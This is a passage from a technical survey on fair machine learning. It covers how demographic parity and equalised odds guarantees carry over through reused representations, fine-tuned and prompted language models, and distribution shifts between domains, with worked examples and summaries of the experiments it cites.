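f(v) = max{ log((2 + v)/(2 − v)) − 2v/(2 + v), v²/2 + v⁴/36 + v⁶/288 }

For small gaps, ψ(Δ) is close to π(1 − π)Δ²/2, so it allows a gap twice as large as the simpler formula does for the same mutual information. On the Adult census data, where π is 0.668, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.20 with ψ requires mutual information below 0.0044, less than 1% of the uncertainty about A, while the simpler formula requires it to be below 0.018. Classifiers can be much fairer than ψ guarantees. In an example that Luo and colleagues take from Gupta's paper, the mutual information was about 0.035 and the gap about 0.15, but guaranteeing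 that gap with ψ would require mutual information of 0.0025.

The mutual information is also hard to calculate, so a developer has to use an upper bound instead. The bound that Luo and colleagues tried is at least I(Z; A) + I(X; Z | A), where the second term measures what the representation reveals about the input beyond group membership. Keeping the bound small therefore removes useful information too. On the Adult dataset, with a permitted gap of 0.20, the method held the actual gap near zero but predicted poorly.

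### Certifying a representation

Their main method, FRG, looks for the worst classifier directly. For a binary prediction and two groups,

Δ = |Cov(Ŷ, A)| / Var(A)

so the classifier whose predictions have the largest covariance with A also has the largest gap. If that classifier's gap is below a threshold ε, so is everyone else's.

FRG trains an encoder on 90% of the training data, with a constraint that favours encoders likely to pass the later test. It then trains an adversary to predict A from Z, runs it on the remaining 10%, and calculates a confidence interval for the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions. The user chooses the largest acceptable difference, ε, and the tolerated probability of error, δ. If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". It does not test a second encoder on the same held-out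 data, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would pass by luck.

Suppose the test uses 1,000 pairs of people, one from each group, and the adversary gives positive predictions to 55% of one group and 50% of the other. The difference is 0.05, with a standard error of about 0.022. For δ = 0.1 the upper end of the interval is about 0.087, so the encoder passes for ε = 0.12 and fails for ε = 0.08.

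The guarantee requires the held-out data. In *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints*, Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund (2026) distinguish limiting a model's information about the sensitive attribute from ensuring that a measured parity gap holds in the wider population. Ensuring that the gap holds also requires either limiting how closely the trained model depends on its particular training sample or measuring the gap on fresh data.

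Luo and colleagues trained FRG and six earlier methods 20 times each on Adult, health insurance records and Californian census data, with δ = 0.1. FRG stayed within the chosen threshold in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Most of the earlier methods exceeded the threshold too often, especially when the threshold was small or the new task was to predict A. On the health data, three of them, including LAFTR, the method of Madras and colleagues, exceeded it more often when the label changed from a comorbidity score to age. FARE, the only earlier method that provides certificates, stayed within the threshold, but its certified gaps were often several times larger than the requested one.

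Strict fairness guarantees can leave a representation with little information for prediction. On the Adult dataset, with ε = 0.035 and 99% confidence, Luo and colleagues tried eight values of a safety margin used in training. Three values produced no encoder, and three produced encoders with an AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) of 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The other two reached 0.59.

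The certificate also assumes the best possible adversary, so it overlooks any dependence that the trained one misses.

### Equalised odds needs the new label

None of this carries over to equalised odds. If the new label has different base rates in the two groups, equalised odds conflicts with demographic parity. When Z is independent of A, a classifier built on Z can then satisfy equalised odds only if its predictions are independent of the label.

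The owner could instead make Z independent of A among people with the same old label, but that guarantees equalised odds only for predicting the old label. Suppose the insurer's representation is a perfect record of who was admitted to hospital. It satisfies equalised odds exactly for admissions, but the vendor uses it to predict diabetes. If 60% of older diabetics and 30% of younger diabetics were admitted, a classifier that flags everyone admitted has a true positive rate of 0.60 for older people and 0.30 for younger people.

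No training method can remove the problem for all labels at once. For any representation Z that distinguishes between people, choose a set R of its possible values and define a new label that is positive when Z lies in R and the person is in group 1, or when neither is true. Among the positive cases, Z then reveals the group exactly. Such a label is contrived, but it shows that a guarantee of equalised odds must be stated for specific labels. Luo and colleagues extend their test to equalised odds by running it separately on the positive and negative cases, which requires the new task's labels.

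The guarantee for demographic parity covers only the source distribution. Suppose Z is 1 for homeowners and 0 for renters. If half of each group own their homes in the source, Z is independent of A there. Now suppose the target has two equal groups, and 80% of group 0 and 20% of group 1 own their homes. The data processing inequality still holds in the target, but I(Z; A) is 0.19, and a classifier that accepts every homeowner has a demographic parity gap of 0.60. FRG's certificate holds for any new label as long as inputs and groups keep the same distribution. Luo and colleagues leave changes in that distribution to future work.

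### Ten new labels for the same patients

LAFTR was an early attempt to test reuse in depth. Its loss has three parts:

α × classification loss + β × reconstruction loss + γ × adversary's success

The reconstruction loss comes from a decoder that tries to recover X from Z and A. This loss keeps information in Z that isn't needed to predict the old label but might be needed to predict a new one. For demographic parity, the adversary's success is its accuracy on group 0 plus its accuracy on group 1, minus 1. This weights the groups equally whatever their sizes, whereas the usual cross-entropy loss can give the adversary a misleading training signal when one group is much larger.

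The best adversary's success on this measure is also an upper limit on the demographic parity gap of every classifier that uses the representation. An adversary could guess the group by copying a classifier's predictions or reversing them, and its success would then equal that classifier's gap. The best adversary does at least as well. For equalised odds, the adversary also receives the label, and the best adversary's success is an upper limit on the sum of the gaps in the two error rates, but only for classifiers that predict that label.

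Madras and colleagues used insurance records for over 60,000 patients, with age above 70 as the sensitive attribute. The original label was whether a patient's Charlson index, a measure of the risk of death from existing illnesses, was above zero. Each of the ten new labels recorded whether the patient had made a claim for a particular common group of conditions. The researchers trained the encoder with the equalised odds adversary, froze it, and trained a classifier with no fairness penalty for each new label. They set α to zero because this worked better, which meant the Charlson label influenced the encoder only through the adversary.

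The averages below come from their results for the individual labels. The gap is the sum of the two error-rate differences.

| Model | Average equalised odds gap |
|---|---|
| Trained directly on the original data | 0.26 |
| Reused representation, no fairness penalty | 0.24 |
| Reused representation, fairness penalty on the old predictions | 0.23 |
| Reused representation, adversary given only the old predictions and labels | 0.25 |
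| LAFTR | 0.16 |

LAFTR was the fairest of the five models on seven of the ten labels, with only slightly lower accuracy than the others. Its gaps were on average about 40% smaller than those of the model trained directly on the data, although the paper's text reports an improvement of about 20%. The two models trained to make fair predictions for the old label were hardly fairer on the new labels than the unpenalised models. Like MIFair, these two models constrain only one classifier's outputs, so a new classifier can use group information that remains in Z.

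The remaining gaps were large for some conditions, up to 0.44 for one group. LAFTR's theorem covers the Charlson label but not the ten new ones, so the improvement on those is an experimental finding. The improvement probably depends on how closely the new labels are related to the Charlson label. Madras and colleagues left open which tasks fairness can transfer between.

### Transfer that makes a model less fair

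A year earlier, Lan and Huan (2017), in *Discriminatory Transfer*, had reported the opposite: transfer made predictions more accurate and less fair. Their data described 1,994 American communities. The label was a high crime rate, and the sensitive attribute was whether more than half of the residents were African American. They divided the communities in two, for example by median income, trained a linear model on one part and used its weights w′ to help train a model on the other:

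minimise mean squared error + μ‖w − w′‖²

A larger μ pulls the new weights w towards the old ones. Fairness here is the ratio of the two groups' true positive rates, where 1 is perfectly fair. As μ rose from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻², accuracy rose but the ratio moved away from 1. The same happened under all four ways of dividing the communities, and when both models were trained jointly.

The first model's unfairness, a ratio of 0.29, cannot fully explain the new model's unfairness. Lan and Huan tested this explanation by starting from a model with a ratio of 0.98, which was much less accurate. As μ increased, fairness at first fell while accuracy rose, but then both improved. Lan and Huan suggest that the pull towards the old weights may exclude some fair solutions, but they offer no proof.

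The two studies are compatible because they tested different things. In LAFTR's experiment, the patients came from one population, the label changed, and training removed group information from the features. Lan and Huan kept the label and changed the population, transferred a model's weights instead of a representation, and used no fairness penalty at any stage. Their result is a warning about ordinary transfer, but they did not test whether a fair representation would have helped.

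### Learning from many tasks

If a developer can learn little about a new task from one old task, they can train on many. Oneto, Donini and colleagues do this in *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations with Theoretical Guarantees*, learning a single linear representation Z = Mx for several tasks at once. For each task t, let cₜ be the difference between the two groups' average inputs. Training requires Mcₜ = 0 for every task, so the two groups have the same average representation within each task.

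Their theorem concerns a new task drawn at random from the same pool as the T training tasks. With probability 1 − δ, the expected value of ‖Mc‖² for the new task exceeds its training average by at most

96 ln(8r²/δ)/T + 6√(s ln(8r²/δ)/T)

where r is the smaller of T and the number of input features, and s measures how large the differences cₜ are. The bound shrinks as the number of tasks grows, however many people each task contains. It needs a great many tasks to say anything. One of the datasets covers 139 London schools, with the prediction of exam scores at each school as a separate task and 22 input features. With 95% confidence the first term alone is 7.8, but under the theorem's own assumptions ‖Mc‖² can never exceed 4.

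The experiments were more encouraging than the theorem. Oneto and colleagues left out one task, trained the representation on the others, froze it, and fitted a new final layer to 70% of the omitted task's data. On new schools, the constraint reduced the demographic parity gap between boys and girls from 0.088 to 0.022, while the error rose from 13.8 to 14.8. On schools used in training, the gap fell from 0.077 to 0.011. Results were similar for university grades and film ratings. A version of LAFTR restricted to linear models had a gap of 0.044 on new schools.

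These figures need some caution. In all eight comparisons on the school data with linear models, the constraint raised the error by exactly 1.07 and lowered the gap by exactly 0.066. Separate experiments, each averaged over 30 random repetitions, would rarely agree so closely. Like a covariance penalty, matching the groups' average scores can also miss other differences between their scores. In an artificial case that Oneto and colleagues describe, both groups have an average score of zero, but a threshold at zero can accept 90% of one group and 10% of the other.

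### Debiasing a model before fine-tuning

So far the encoder has stayed frozen, but developers who adapt a pretrained language model usually fine-tune it, continuing to train all its weights on the new task. The data processing argument no longer applies, because the new encoder computes a new representation from X, and X still contains whatever information about A the first round of training removed from Z. If that information helps to predict the new label, fine-tuning can reduce the training loss by restoring it.

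In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), Jin, Barbieri and colleagues tested how much debiasing survives when a model is fine-tuned again. They fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on one dataset with a bias-reduction method, discarded the classifier, and fine-tuned the encoder again without any such method. Some experiments used an adversary in the first stage. The simplest experiment instead penalised the model for relying on words such as "Muslim" when it judged whether a post was hateful. It used half of a collection of posts from the social network Gab for the first stage and the other half for the second.

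| Measure (lower is fairer) | Ordinary first stage | Debiased first stage | Debiasing in the final training only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive disparity, Gab posts | 37.4 | 34.3 | 18.7 |
| False positive disparity, template sentences | 17.7 | 10.0 | 4.8 |
| False positive rate, news sentences naming a group | 25% | 19% | 16% |

Some of the debiasing effect remained on template and news sentences, but very little remained on the Gab posts, even though both stages used data from the same source. Debiasing during the final training worked better on every measure. Jin and colleagues conclude from their wider experiments with different datasets and tasks that the benefits transfer, though less reliably when one model has to deal with several kinds of bias.

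Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*. They altered RoBERTa before fine-tuning it on two tasks, predicting a person's occupation from an online biography and detecting toxic comments. One alteration, SentDebias, finds and subtracts the directions in the word embeddings that correspond to gender. It reduced the model's tendency to associate occupations with "he" or "she", but after fine-tuning, the differences in accuracy between biographies with male and female pronouns were almost unchanged. The model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon when the pronouns were male. Even with SentDebias at 50 times its normal strength, the differences across occupations had a correlation of 0.96 with those of the unaltered model.

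The fine-tuning data explained much more of the disparity than the pretrained model's bias did. In a regression, reducing the pretrained model's pronoun bias by as much as SentDebias did for nurses was associated with only a 0.5% change in the ratio of women's to men's true positive rates. A 10% increase in the share of female biographies in an occupation was associated with a 6.5% change. When Steed and colleagues trained RoBERTa on the biographies from random initial weights, without pretraining, it developed similar disparities.

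Balancing the fine-tuning data to include equal numbers of male and female biographies in each occupation barely changed the disparities either. Removing every comment that mentioned an identity term from the toxicity data changed the pattern of bias only in the model without pretraining. The pretrained model had apparently already learned to treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of toxicity. Salman, Jain and colleagues found that biases from pretraining could also survive in image models, even when the new dataset had been explicitly debiased.

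The results of the two language studies probably differ because of what each study changed. Jin and colleagues retrained the whole encoder on a labelled task, often one close to the final task. SentDebias changes only the word embeddings, so the layers above them can still contain the same associations. Steed and colleagues consider the results compatible, since both studies found that fine-tuning can partly overwrite what a model learned earlier.

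Results on newer models give more support for changing the base model, but they come from a different kind of reuse. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) learns a set of debiasing weights for the base versions of Llama and Mistral. Loading the same weights into the instruction-tuned versions also reduced bias strongly, with little loss in language modelling. The paper infers that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be essentially unbiased too. However, the experiment added the weights after instruction tuning, so it did not test whether later training would undo the correction. Instruction tuning is also less likely to teach a model a strong link between group and label than training on biographies in which most surgeons are men.

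Many users now adapt a model by prompting alone, which leaves its weights unchanged. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared bias in pretrained language models with bias in their answers to prompts, on question answering and on working out whom a pronoun refers to. The two were strongly correlated for gender and age and moderately for religion and nationality, and they remained correlated when the examples in the prompt varied. None of the debiasing prompts tested reduced the carry-over of bias consistently across models and tasks. Prompting uses no new training set that could overwrite the model's associations, so correcting the base model should matter more here than in the experiments of Steed and colleagues.

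## Which changes between domains break which kind of fairness?

A model that moves to a new population usually keeps its label Y, but the distribution of the data changes. The joint distribution of inputs, labels and groups can be written as a product in two ways:

P(X, Y, A) = P(A) × P(Y | A) × P(X | Y, A)

P(X, Y, A) = P(A) × P(X | A) × P(Y | X, A)

Suppose a classifier satisfies a fairness criterion in the source domain and is applied to the target domain without retraining. If only one part of the data distribution changes between the domains, whether the classifier still satisfies the criterion depends on which part changes.

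| What changes | What stays the same | Demographic parity | Equalised odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group proportions | Inputs and labels within each group | Holds | Holds |
| Base rates within groups | Inputs, given label and group | Can fail | Holds |
| Inputs, given label and group | Base rates within groups | Can fail | Can fail |
| Relation of input to label | Inputs within each group | Holds | Can fail |

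### Group proportions

Suppose the target hospital has a higher proportion of older patients than the source, but the older patients at the two hospitals are alike, and so are the younger ones. P(X, Y | A) is then the same at both hospitals. Demographic parity and equalised odds compare rates calculated separately for each group, so neither gap changes.

Overall rates do change. Taturyan and colleagues' argument about the overall rate of positive predictions also applies to the true positive rate. If p is the share of group 1 among positive cases, then

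overall TPR = TPR₀ + p × (TPR₁ − TPR₀)

If a classifier's true positive rate is 0.90 for group 0 and 0.70 for group 1, it detects 88% of positive cases at a hospital where group 1 makes up 10% of them, and 72% at a hospital where group 1 makes up 90%. The equal opportunity gap is 0.20 at both hospitals.

This guarantee covers only the groups recorded in the data. If the mix of patients within a recorded group changes, both criteria can fail, just as a fair model can become unfair when the mix of scanners changes.

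### Base rates within groups

Asiaee and Aryan study the case where a disease becomes more common in one group but looks the same in the people who have it. P(Y | A) changes and P(X | Y, A) does not, which they call group-conditional prior probability shift. A classifier gives a positive prediction when X falls in some region R, so

P_target(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P_target(X in R | Y = y, A = a) = P_source(X in R | Y = y, A = a)

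Each group therefore keeps its true and false positive rates, and the equalised odds gap carries over exactly, whether or not it was zero. The rate of positive predictions also depends on the group's base rate bₐ:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = FPRₐ + bₐ × (TPRₐ − FPRₐ)

For example, suppose a model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. With base rates of 50%, it selects 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 50% of each group. If group 1's base rate falls to 20%, its selection rate falls to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 32%. Equalised odds still holds, but the demographic parity gap is now 18 percentage points.

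Predictive parity, which requires the share of positive predictions that are correct to be equal across groups, also fails. That share stays at 80% in group 0 but falls to 50% in group 1. The two groups still have the same overall error rate, but only because the model misses 20% of positive cases and wrongly selects 20% of negative ones. If it had missed 10% and wrongly selected 30%, group 1's error rate would have risen from 20% to 26%.

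Asiaee and Aryan also prove that demographic parity can hold both before and after such a shift only if

(change in b₀) × (TPR₀ − FPR₀) = (change in b₁) × (TPR₁ − FPR₁)

A useful classifier would satisfy this only by coincidence. The paper says parity also survives if both base rates change in the same ratio, but its own formula contradicts this. If TPR − FPR is 0.6 in both groups, doubling a base rate of 0.2 raises the selection rate by 0.12, while doubling a base rate of 0.4 raises it by 0.24.

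The same reasoning applies to a representation Z. Because Z is a function of X, P(Z | Y, A) also stays the same. If Z is independent of A within each label in the source, this also holds in the target, and every classifier built on Z satisfies equalised odds there. If Z is independent of A only overall, a change in one group's base rate will generally make Z depend on A. A developer who expects base rates to change therefore has a reason to apply the penalty within each label.

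### Changed inputs and changed labels

A new scanner can change P(X | Y, A), which can break both demographic parity and equalised odds. Suppose the classifier in the example still detects 80% of cases in group 0 but only 60% in group 1, with base rates of 50% and unchanged false positive rates. The gap in true positive rates is then 0.20, and the demographic parity gap is 0.10. Equalised odds still holds only if the error rates change equally in both groups, and the source data cannot guarantee this.

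The relation between input and label can also change while the inputs stay the same, for instance when an institution redefines the label. Demographic parity then carries over exactly, because each group's rate of positive predictions, P(X in R | A), doesn't involve the label. So does the overall independence of Z and A.

Equalised odds can fail even when selection rates and base rates stay the same. In the example with 50% base rates, 80% of the people selected and 20% of the people rejected are truly positive. Suppose these shares become 60% and 40% in group 1. Its selection rate and base rate are still 50%, but its true positive rate is now 0.6 and its false positive rate 0.4, so the groups differ by 0.20 on each. The near-constant parity gap that Ding and colleagues found between 2014 and 2018 is therefore not evidence that error rates were equally stable.

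### Correcting for new base rates without target labels

A developer who needs demographic parity in the target domain can sometimes restore it without labels. Asiaee and Aryan propose a three-step method for this that requires inputs and group memberships from the target.

The first step estimates each group's new base rate. One way is to solve the formula for the selection rate:

new bₐ = (selection rate in the target − FPRₐ) / (TPRₐ − FPRₐ)

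The two error rates come from the source data. In the example, group 1's selection rate of 32% gives a base rate of (0.32 − 0.20)/0.60 = 0.20, which is correct.

The second step corrects the model's predicted probabilities with Bayes' rule:

target odds = source odds × (new bₐ / old bₐ) × (1 − old bₐ)/(1 − new bₐ)

For group 1 this multiplies the odds by 0.25, so a predicted probability of 0.70 becomes 0.37. The third step chooses a separate threshold for each group so that all groups have the same selection rate. It tries a range of shared rates and keeps the one with the lowest estimated error.

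In tests of the method on artificial data with two groups, the equalised odds gap stayed at about 0.03 as the base rates varied, while the demographic parity gap ranged from near zero to over 0.20. In one test, the groups' base rates changed from 0.3 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 0.3.

| | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equalised odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged classifier | 0.827 | 0.106 | 0.029 |
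| New thresholds only | 0.810 | 0.023 | 0.149 |
| Corrected probabilities and new thresholds | 0.810 | 0.020 | 0.152 |

Correcting the probabilities made almost no difference. The correction never changes the order of people within a group, so at a given selection rate the model selects the same people with or without it. The correction affects only the choice of the common rate and the estimate of accuracy. Restoring demographic parity made the equalised odds gap about five times as large.

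On the Adult census data, resampled to give base rates of 0.15 and 0.40, the method reduced the parity gap from 0.189 to 0.013 and accuracy from 0.846 to 0.821. Both experiments used data constructed to satisfy the assumption, so the results confirm the algebra but don't show how often real populations change this way. Asiaee and Aryan also describe tests on COMPAS and a medical expenditure survey, but report no results for them.

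If the assumption fails, the method can attribute the change to the wrong cause. Suppose group 1's base rate is still 50%, but a new scanner has reduced its true positive rate to 0.6. The selection rate falls to 40%, and the first step wrongly estimates the base rate as 33%. The third step still equalises selection rates because it measures them directly, but the error estimate is wrong and misses the drop in the true positive rate. The method also requires each person's group label when the model is in use, which a training penalty doesn't.

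### What demographic parity costs when base rates differ

When base rates differ, demographic parity forces a minimum of errors, as in Shkabrii and colleagues' experiment on celebrity faces. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, were the first to quantify this minimum. Within a group, the rate of positive predictions can differ from the base rate only because of errors, so

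error rate in group a ≥ | bₐ − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) |

Under demographic parity both groups have the same rate of positive predictions, s. Adding the two inequalities gives

error₀ + error₁ ≥ | b₀ − s | + | s − b₁ | ≥ | b₀ − b₁ |

If two groups have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2 and the predictions satisfy parity exactly, the groups' error rates must add up to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. This holds for every encoder and classifier, even if the input reveals the label perfectly. Any remaining parity gap lowers the minimum sum by the same amount.

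The errors can be split between the groups in different ways under the same bound. A model that selects 35% of each group can be wrong about 15% of each. A model that selects 50% of each can make no errors on group 0 and be wrong about 30% of group 1. If group 1 is a tenth of the population, the second model's overall error rate is only 3%, so training for overall accuracy favours it.

*Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2022) shows that when Y and A are dependent, no representation can keep all the information about the label Y and none about the group A. If the two groups are the same size and have base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, a representation that determines Y must share at least 0.05 nats of mutual information with A.

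The minimum error under parity depends on the base rates, which can change between domains. If both groups have a base rate of 0.5 in the source, parity need not increase error there, and no test on source data will show that it does. If the base rates in the target are 0.5 and 0.2, any classifier that satisfies parity there has group error rates that add up to at least 0.3. The unchanged classifier in the earlier example avoids this constraint only because it no longer satisfies parity in the target.

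The opposite change can be worse. Suppose the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2 in the source, the input determines the label, and training with the penalty produces a model that selects 35% of each group with as few errors as possible. It misses 30% of the positive cases in group 0 and wrongly selects 19% of the negative cases in group 1. If both base rates are 0.5 in the target, and P(X | Y, A) is unchanged, the model selects 35% of group 0 and 59% of group 1. A model trained without the penalty could have made no errors and selected 50% of each group, so here the penalty creates the gap in the target.

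Real models often make more errors than the minimum, so parity can add less error than the bound suggests. Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes. Without an adversary, the parity gap was 0.189, and men's and women's error rates added up to 0.275. With an adversary of weight 5, the gap was 0.032 and the sum was 0.295, well above the minimum of 0.165. Raising the weight to 50 reduced the gap by only 0.004 but increased the sum to 0.360. The difference between the two error rates barely changed, from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.112 at the highest weight.

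*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) discusses accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. Like equalised odds, this criterion permits a perfect predictor whatever the groups' base rates.

### Which penalty suits which cause

A developer may not know how the target will differ, but may know how the data come about. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from predictors that would give the same answer if a person's attribute were different and everything it doesn't affect stayed the same. Nobody can observe the altered inputs, but such a predictor must satisfy an independence condition that a developer can measure. The condition depends on the causes at work:

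- If the label causes the input, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray, predictions must be independent of A within each label.
- If the input causes the label, and the label and attribute are linked by a hidden common cause, predictions must be independent of A overall.
- If the input causes the label, and the link arises because the label and attribute affect who enters the dataset, predictions must again be independent of A within each label. This case also requires the link to be purely spurious.

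"Purely spurious" means that, once A is known, the part of the input that A doesn't affect contains all of the input's information about the label.

These conditions agree with the shift-by-shift results, because in each case the criterion to enforce is the one that still holds after the shift. When disease and sex together produce an X-ray, a new population can have different base rates while P(X | Y, A) stays the same, so equalised odds still holds. A change in a hidden common cause alters the relation between input and label but does not change the distribution of inputs within each group, so demographic parity still holds.

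The condition is necessary for a predictor to ignore the attribute, but not sufficient, because a predictor can satisfy it on average and still respond to the attribute in individual cases.

Whether removing the attribute's influence improves predictions depends on whether the attribute's link to the label is purely spurious. If it is, and the source domain contains enough combinations of attribute and label, the best predictor that ignores the attribute also has the best worst-case performance across domains with the same causes and the same overall label rate. If there is a hidden common cause, the proof also assumes that the effects of the input and of that cause add up without interacting.

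If the link is not purely spurious, removal discards information that is useful in every domain. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful. Enthusiastic reviewers may write longer and more detailed reviews, which are more helpful. A predictor that ignores everything affected by enthusiasm also ignores length and detail, so it loses accuracy in every domain.

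### Testing the causal conditions

Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, study the case where the label causes the input, under four conditions:

- The label and the attribute both affect the input, and they are correlated, but neither causes the other.
- The label affects the input only through certain features, which some function of the input can recover exactly.
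- Every combination of label and group that occurs in the target also occurs in the source.
- The overall share of positive labels stays the same, though the mix of groups within each label may change.

A model's average loss in any such domain is

Σ_y P(Y = y) × [P(A = 0 | Y = y) × L₀y + P(A = 1 | Y = y) × L₁y]

where Lₐy is its average loss for people in group a with label y. If predictions are independent of A within each label, L₀y equals L₁y, so the mix of groups has no effect on the total. The model gives up some accuracy in the source, but its performance cannot deteriorate in these targets. The best model of this kind satisfies equalised odds. It violates demographic parity wherever label and group are correlated.

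The test used 21,232 chest X-ray studies of patients with pneumonia or with no abnormal finding. The training data left out many healthy women, so that 90% of pneumonia cases were women and 90% of healthy patients were men. As a result, about 79% of the women and 5% of the men had pneumonia. By Zhao and Gordon's bound, demographic parity would force the error rates for women and men to add up to at least about 0.75.

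Makar and D'Amour compared four networks on test sets in which the 90% figure varied from 10% to 95%. The network without a penalty did best on data like the training set, but it had learned to treat being female as a sign of pneumonia, so its performance fell quickly as that link weakened and reversed. A network with an MMD penalty on overall dependence learned to treat being female as evidence against pneumonia, because it had to offset the very different base rates of men and women to give them similar predictions.

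The third network had the penalty that the theory recommends, MMD within each label, but it still relied on sex to some extent. An average batch of 64 contained only about two men with pneumonia, too few for a reliable estimate. The fourth network was trained on weighted data, with each case weighted by

P(Y = y) × P(A = a) / P(Y = y, A = a)

Each man with pneumonia had a weight of 6.6 and each woman with pneumonia a weight of 0.38, so label and sex were unrelated in the weighted data. With these weights, a penalty on overall dependence no longer conflicts with good predictions, and the program doesn't have to divide the batch by label. The network trained this way had the smallest equalised odds gap and the most stable loss across the test sets, but it did worse than the first and third networks on data like the training set.

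The test is favourable to the theory because the researchers created the shift by sampling, so the last two conditions and the stability of P(X | Y, A) hold by design. The second condition seems the least likely to hold in other settings. Makar and D'Amour say it is plausible for pneumonia and sex, but they give diagnosing heart conditions from an electrocardiogram as a counterexample. Heart conditions look very different in children and adults, so a model needs information about age to interpret the trace, and a penalty that removes that information could harm both groups.

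Veitch and colleagues compared the two penalties on text. They fine-tuned the language model BERT on Amazon clothing reviews, with positive or negative sentiment in place of a sensitive attribute. One model predicted whether the product had a particular category tag, which affects what reviewers write. The other predicted whether readers found the review helpful, which depends on the text. The label matched the sentiment in 30% of the training reviews, and this share varied between test sets.

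Without a penalty, accuracy fell sharply as the share rose, and at 80% the helpfulness model did worse than chance. Penalising dependence within each label gave the best accuracy across domains for the category tag, while penalising overall dependence gave the best accuracy for helpfulness. Overall dependence was the wrong thing to penalise in the category model, and doing so made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives. These results support matching the penalty to the causes, but the experiments measured accuracy and sensitivity to wording, not fairness between groups of people.

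Jones and colleagues found less benefit in a larger experiment with medical images. They used 11 combinations of dataset and attribute from chest X-rays, skin photographs and eye images. In the training data for one group, they blurred half of the positive images, removed half of the positive cases, or labelled half of the positive cases as negative, then tested the models on unaltered data. Over 660 training runs, adversarial penalties improved the affected group's accuracy only when its images were blurred and a classifier could easily identify the group from the image. Where the groups were hard to tell apart, the penalties substantially reduced accuracy for both groups. Penalties applied within each label showed the same pattern.

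Removing positive cases changes a group's base rate, but the penalty brought no benefit there, unlike in the pneumonia result. The link between group membership and the label was probably too weak. Removing half of the positive cases lowers a base rate of 50% to 33%, whereas Makar and D'Amour's training data had base rates of 79% and 5%. When the link is weak, an unpenalised model gains much less from relying on group membership, so a penalty has little to correct and can still damage useful features.

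Equalised odds can be misleading when measured on biased labels. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, consider crime records where race affects whether the police record an offence but not whether someone commits one. Suppose 30% of each group offend, and the police record 80% of offenders in group 1 but only 40% in group 0. A perfect predictor of offending satisfies demographic parity. Measured against the records, however, its false positive rate is 0.08 in group 1 and 0.20 in group 0, because unrecorded offenders are counted as innocent and group 0 has a larger share of them. Anthis and Veitch show that in this setting demographic parity is the right test of whether a predictor is unaffected by race. They find no simple conditions under which such a predictor is also the most accurate, since the true labels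 are never observed.

A developer can check some of these conditions before deployment. They can count cases to see whether every combination of label and group occurs in the source, and use unlabelled target data to see whether the inputs within each group have changed. It is harder to check whether P(X | Y, A) has stayed the same, because a direct comparison requires labelled target data.

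## How can a small labelled sample from the target help fairness carry over?

A labelled sample from the target makes that comparison possible, but a small one gives only a rough estimate. Suppose a developer has 50 labelled negatives from each group, and the classifier's false positive rate is about 0.10 in both. The difference between the two measured rates then has a standard error of 0.06, so even a classifier with equal true rates would show a gap of 0.10 or more about one time in ten. With 1,000 negatives from each group, the standard error falls to 0.013.

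Schumann and colleagues were the first to work out in theory how to combine a small labelled target sample with plentiful source data. They measure fairness mainly by the difference in false positive rates, their version of equal opportunity.

### Each group's own change

The core of their bound is the triangle inequality. Let s₀ and s₁ be the two groups' false positive rates in the source, and t₀ and t₁ their rates in the target. Then

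t₀ − t₁ = (s₀ − s₁) + (t₀ − s₀) − (t₁ − s₁)

and therefore

|t₀ − t₁| ≤ |s₀ − s₁| + |t₀ − s₀| + |t₁ − s₁|

The target gap is at most the source gap plus the change in each group's error rate. If the source gap is 0.01 and the two rates change by 0.03 and 0.08, the target gap can be as large as 0.12, for instance when the rates move apart from 0.10 and 0.11 to 0.07 and 0.19. If both rates rise instead, to 0.13 and 0.19, the gap is 0.06.

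This holds for any classifier, but it requires the target error rates of the particular classifier in use. Training changes the classifier at every step, so a developer needs a limit that covers all the classifiers that training might produce. Schumann and colleagues take one from the theory of domain adaptation, where Shai Ben-David and colleagues had used it to bound accuracy. For a class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones, the H-divergence between two distributions D and D′ is

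d_H(D, D′) = 2 × max over g in H of |P_D(g = 1) − P_D′(g = 1)|

Half the divergence is the most that any classifier's rate of positive predictions can change between D and D′. If D and D′ are the true negatives of one group in the source and the target, that rate is the group's false positive rate. So

target gap ≤ source gap + ½ d_H(group 0 negatives) + ½ d_H(group 1 negatives)

To estimate the divergence, the developer trains a classifier from H to tell source cases from target cases. Suppose the best one labels 70% of the target cases and 40% of the source cases as "target". The difference is 0.30, and the divergence is twice that, 0.60. For any classifier in H, the false positive rate for this group therefore differs by at most 0.30 between the two samples.

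### The full theorem

The published theorem has two further kinds of term. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of samples,

target gap ≤ source gap + ½ d̂₀ + ½ d̂₁ + 8√((2v log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m) + J₀ + J₁

Here d̂₀ and d̂₁ are divergences measured on samples of m negatives from each group in each domain. They are computed over the regions where two classifiers from H disagree, which form a somewhat larger class than H.

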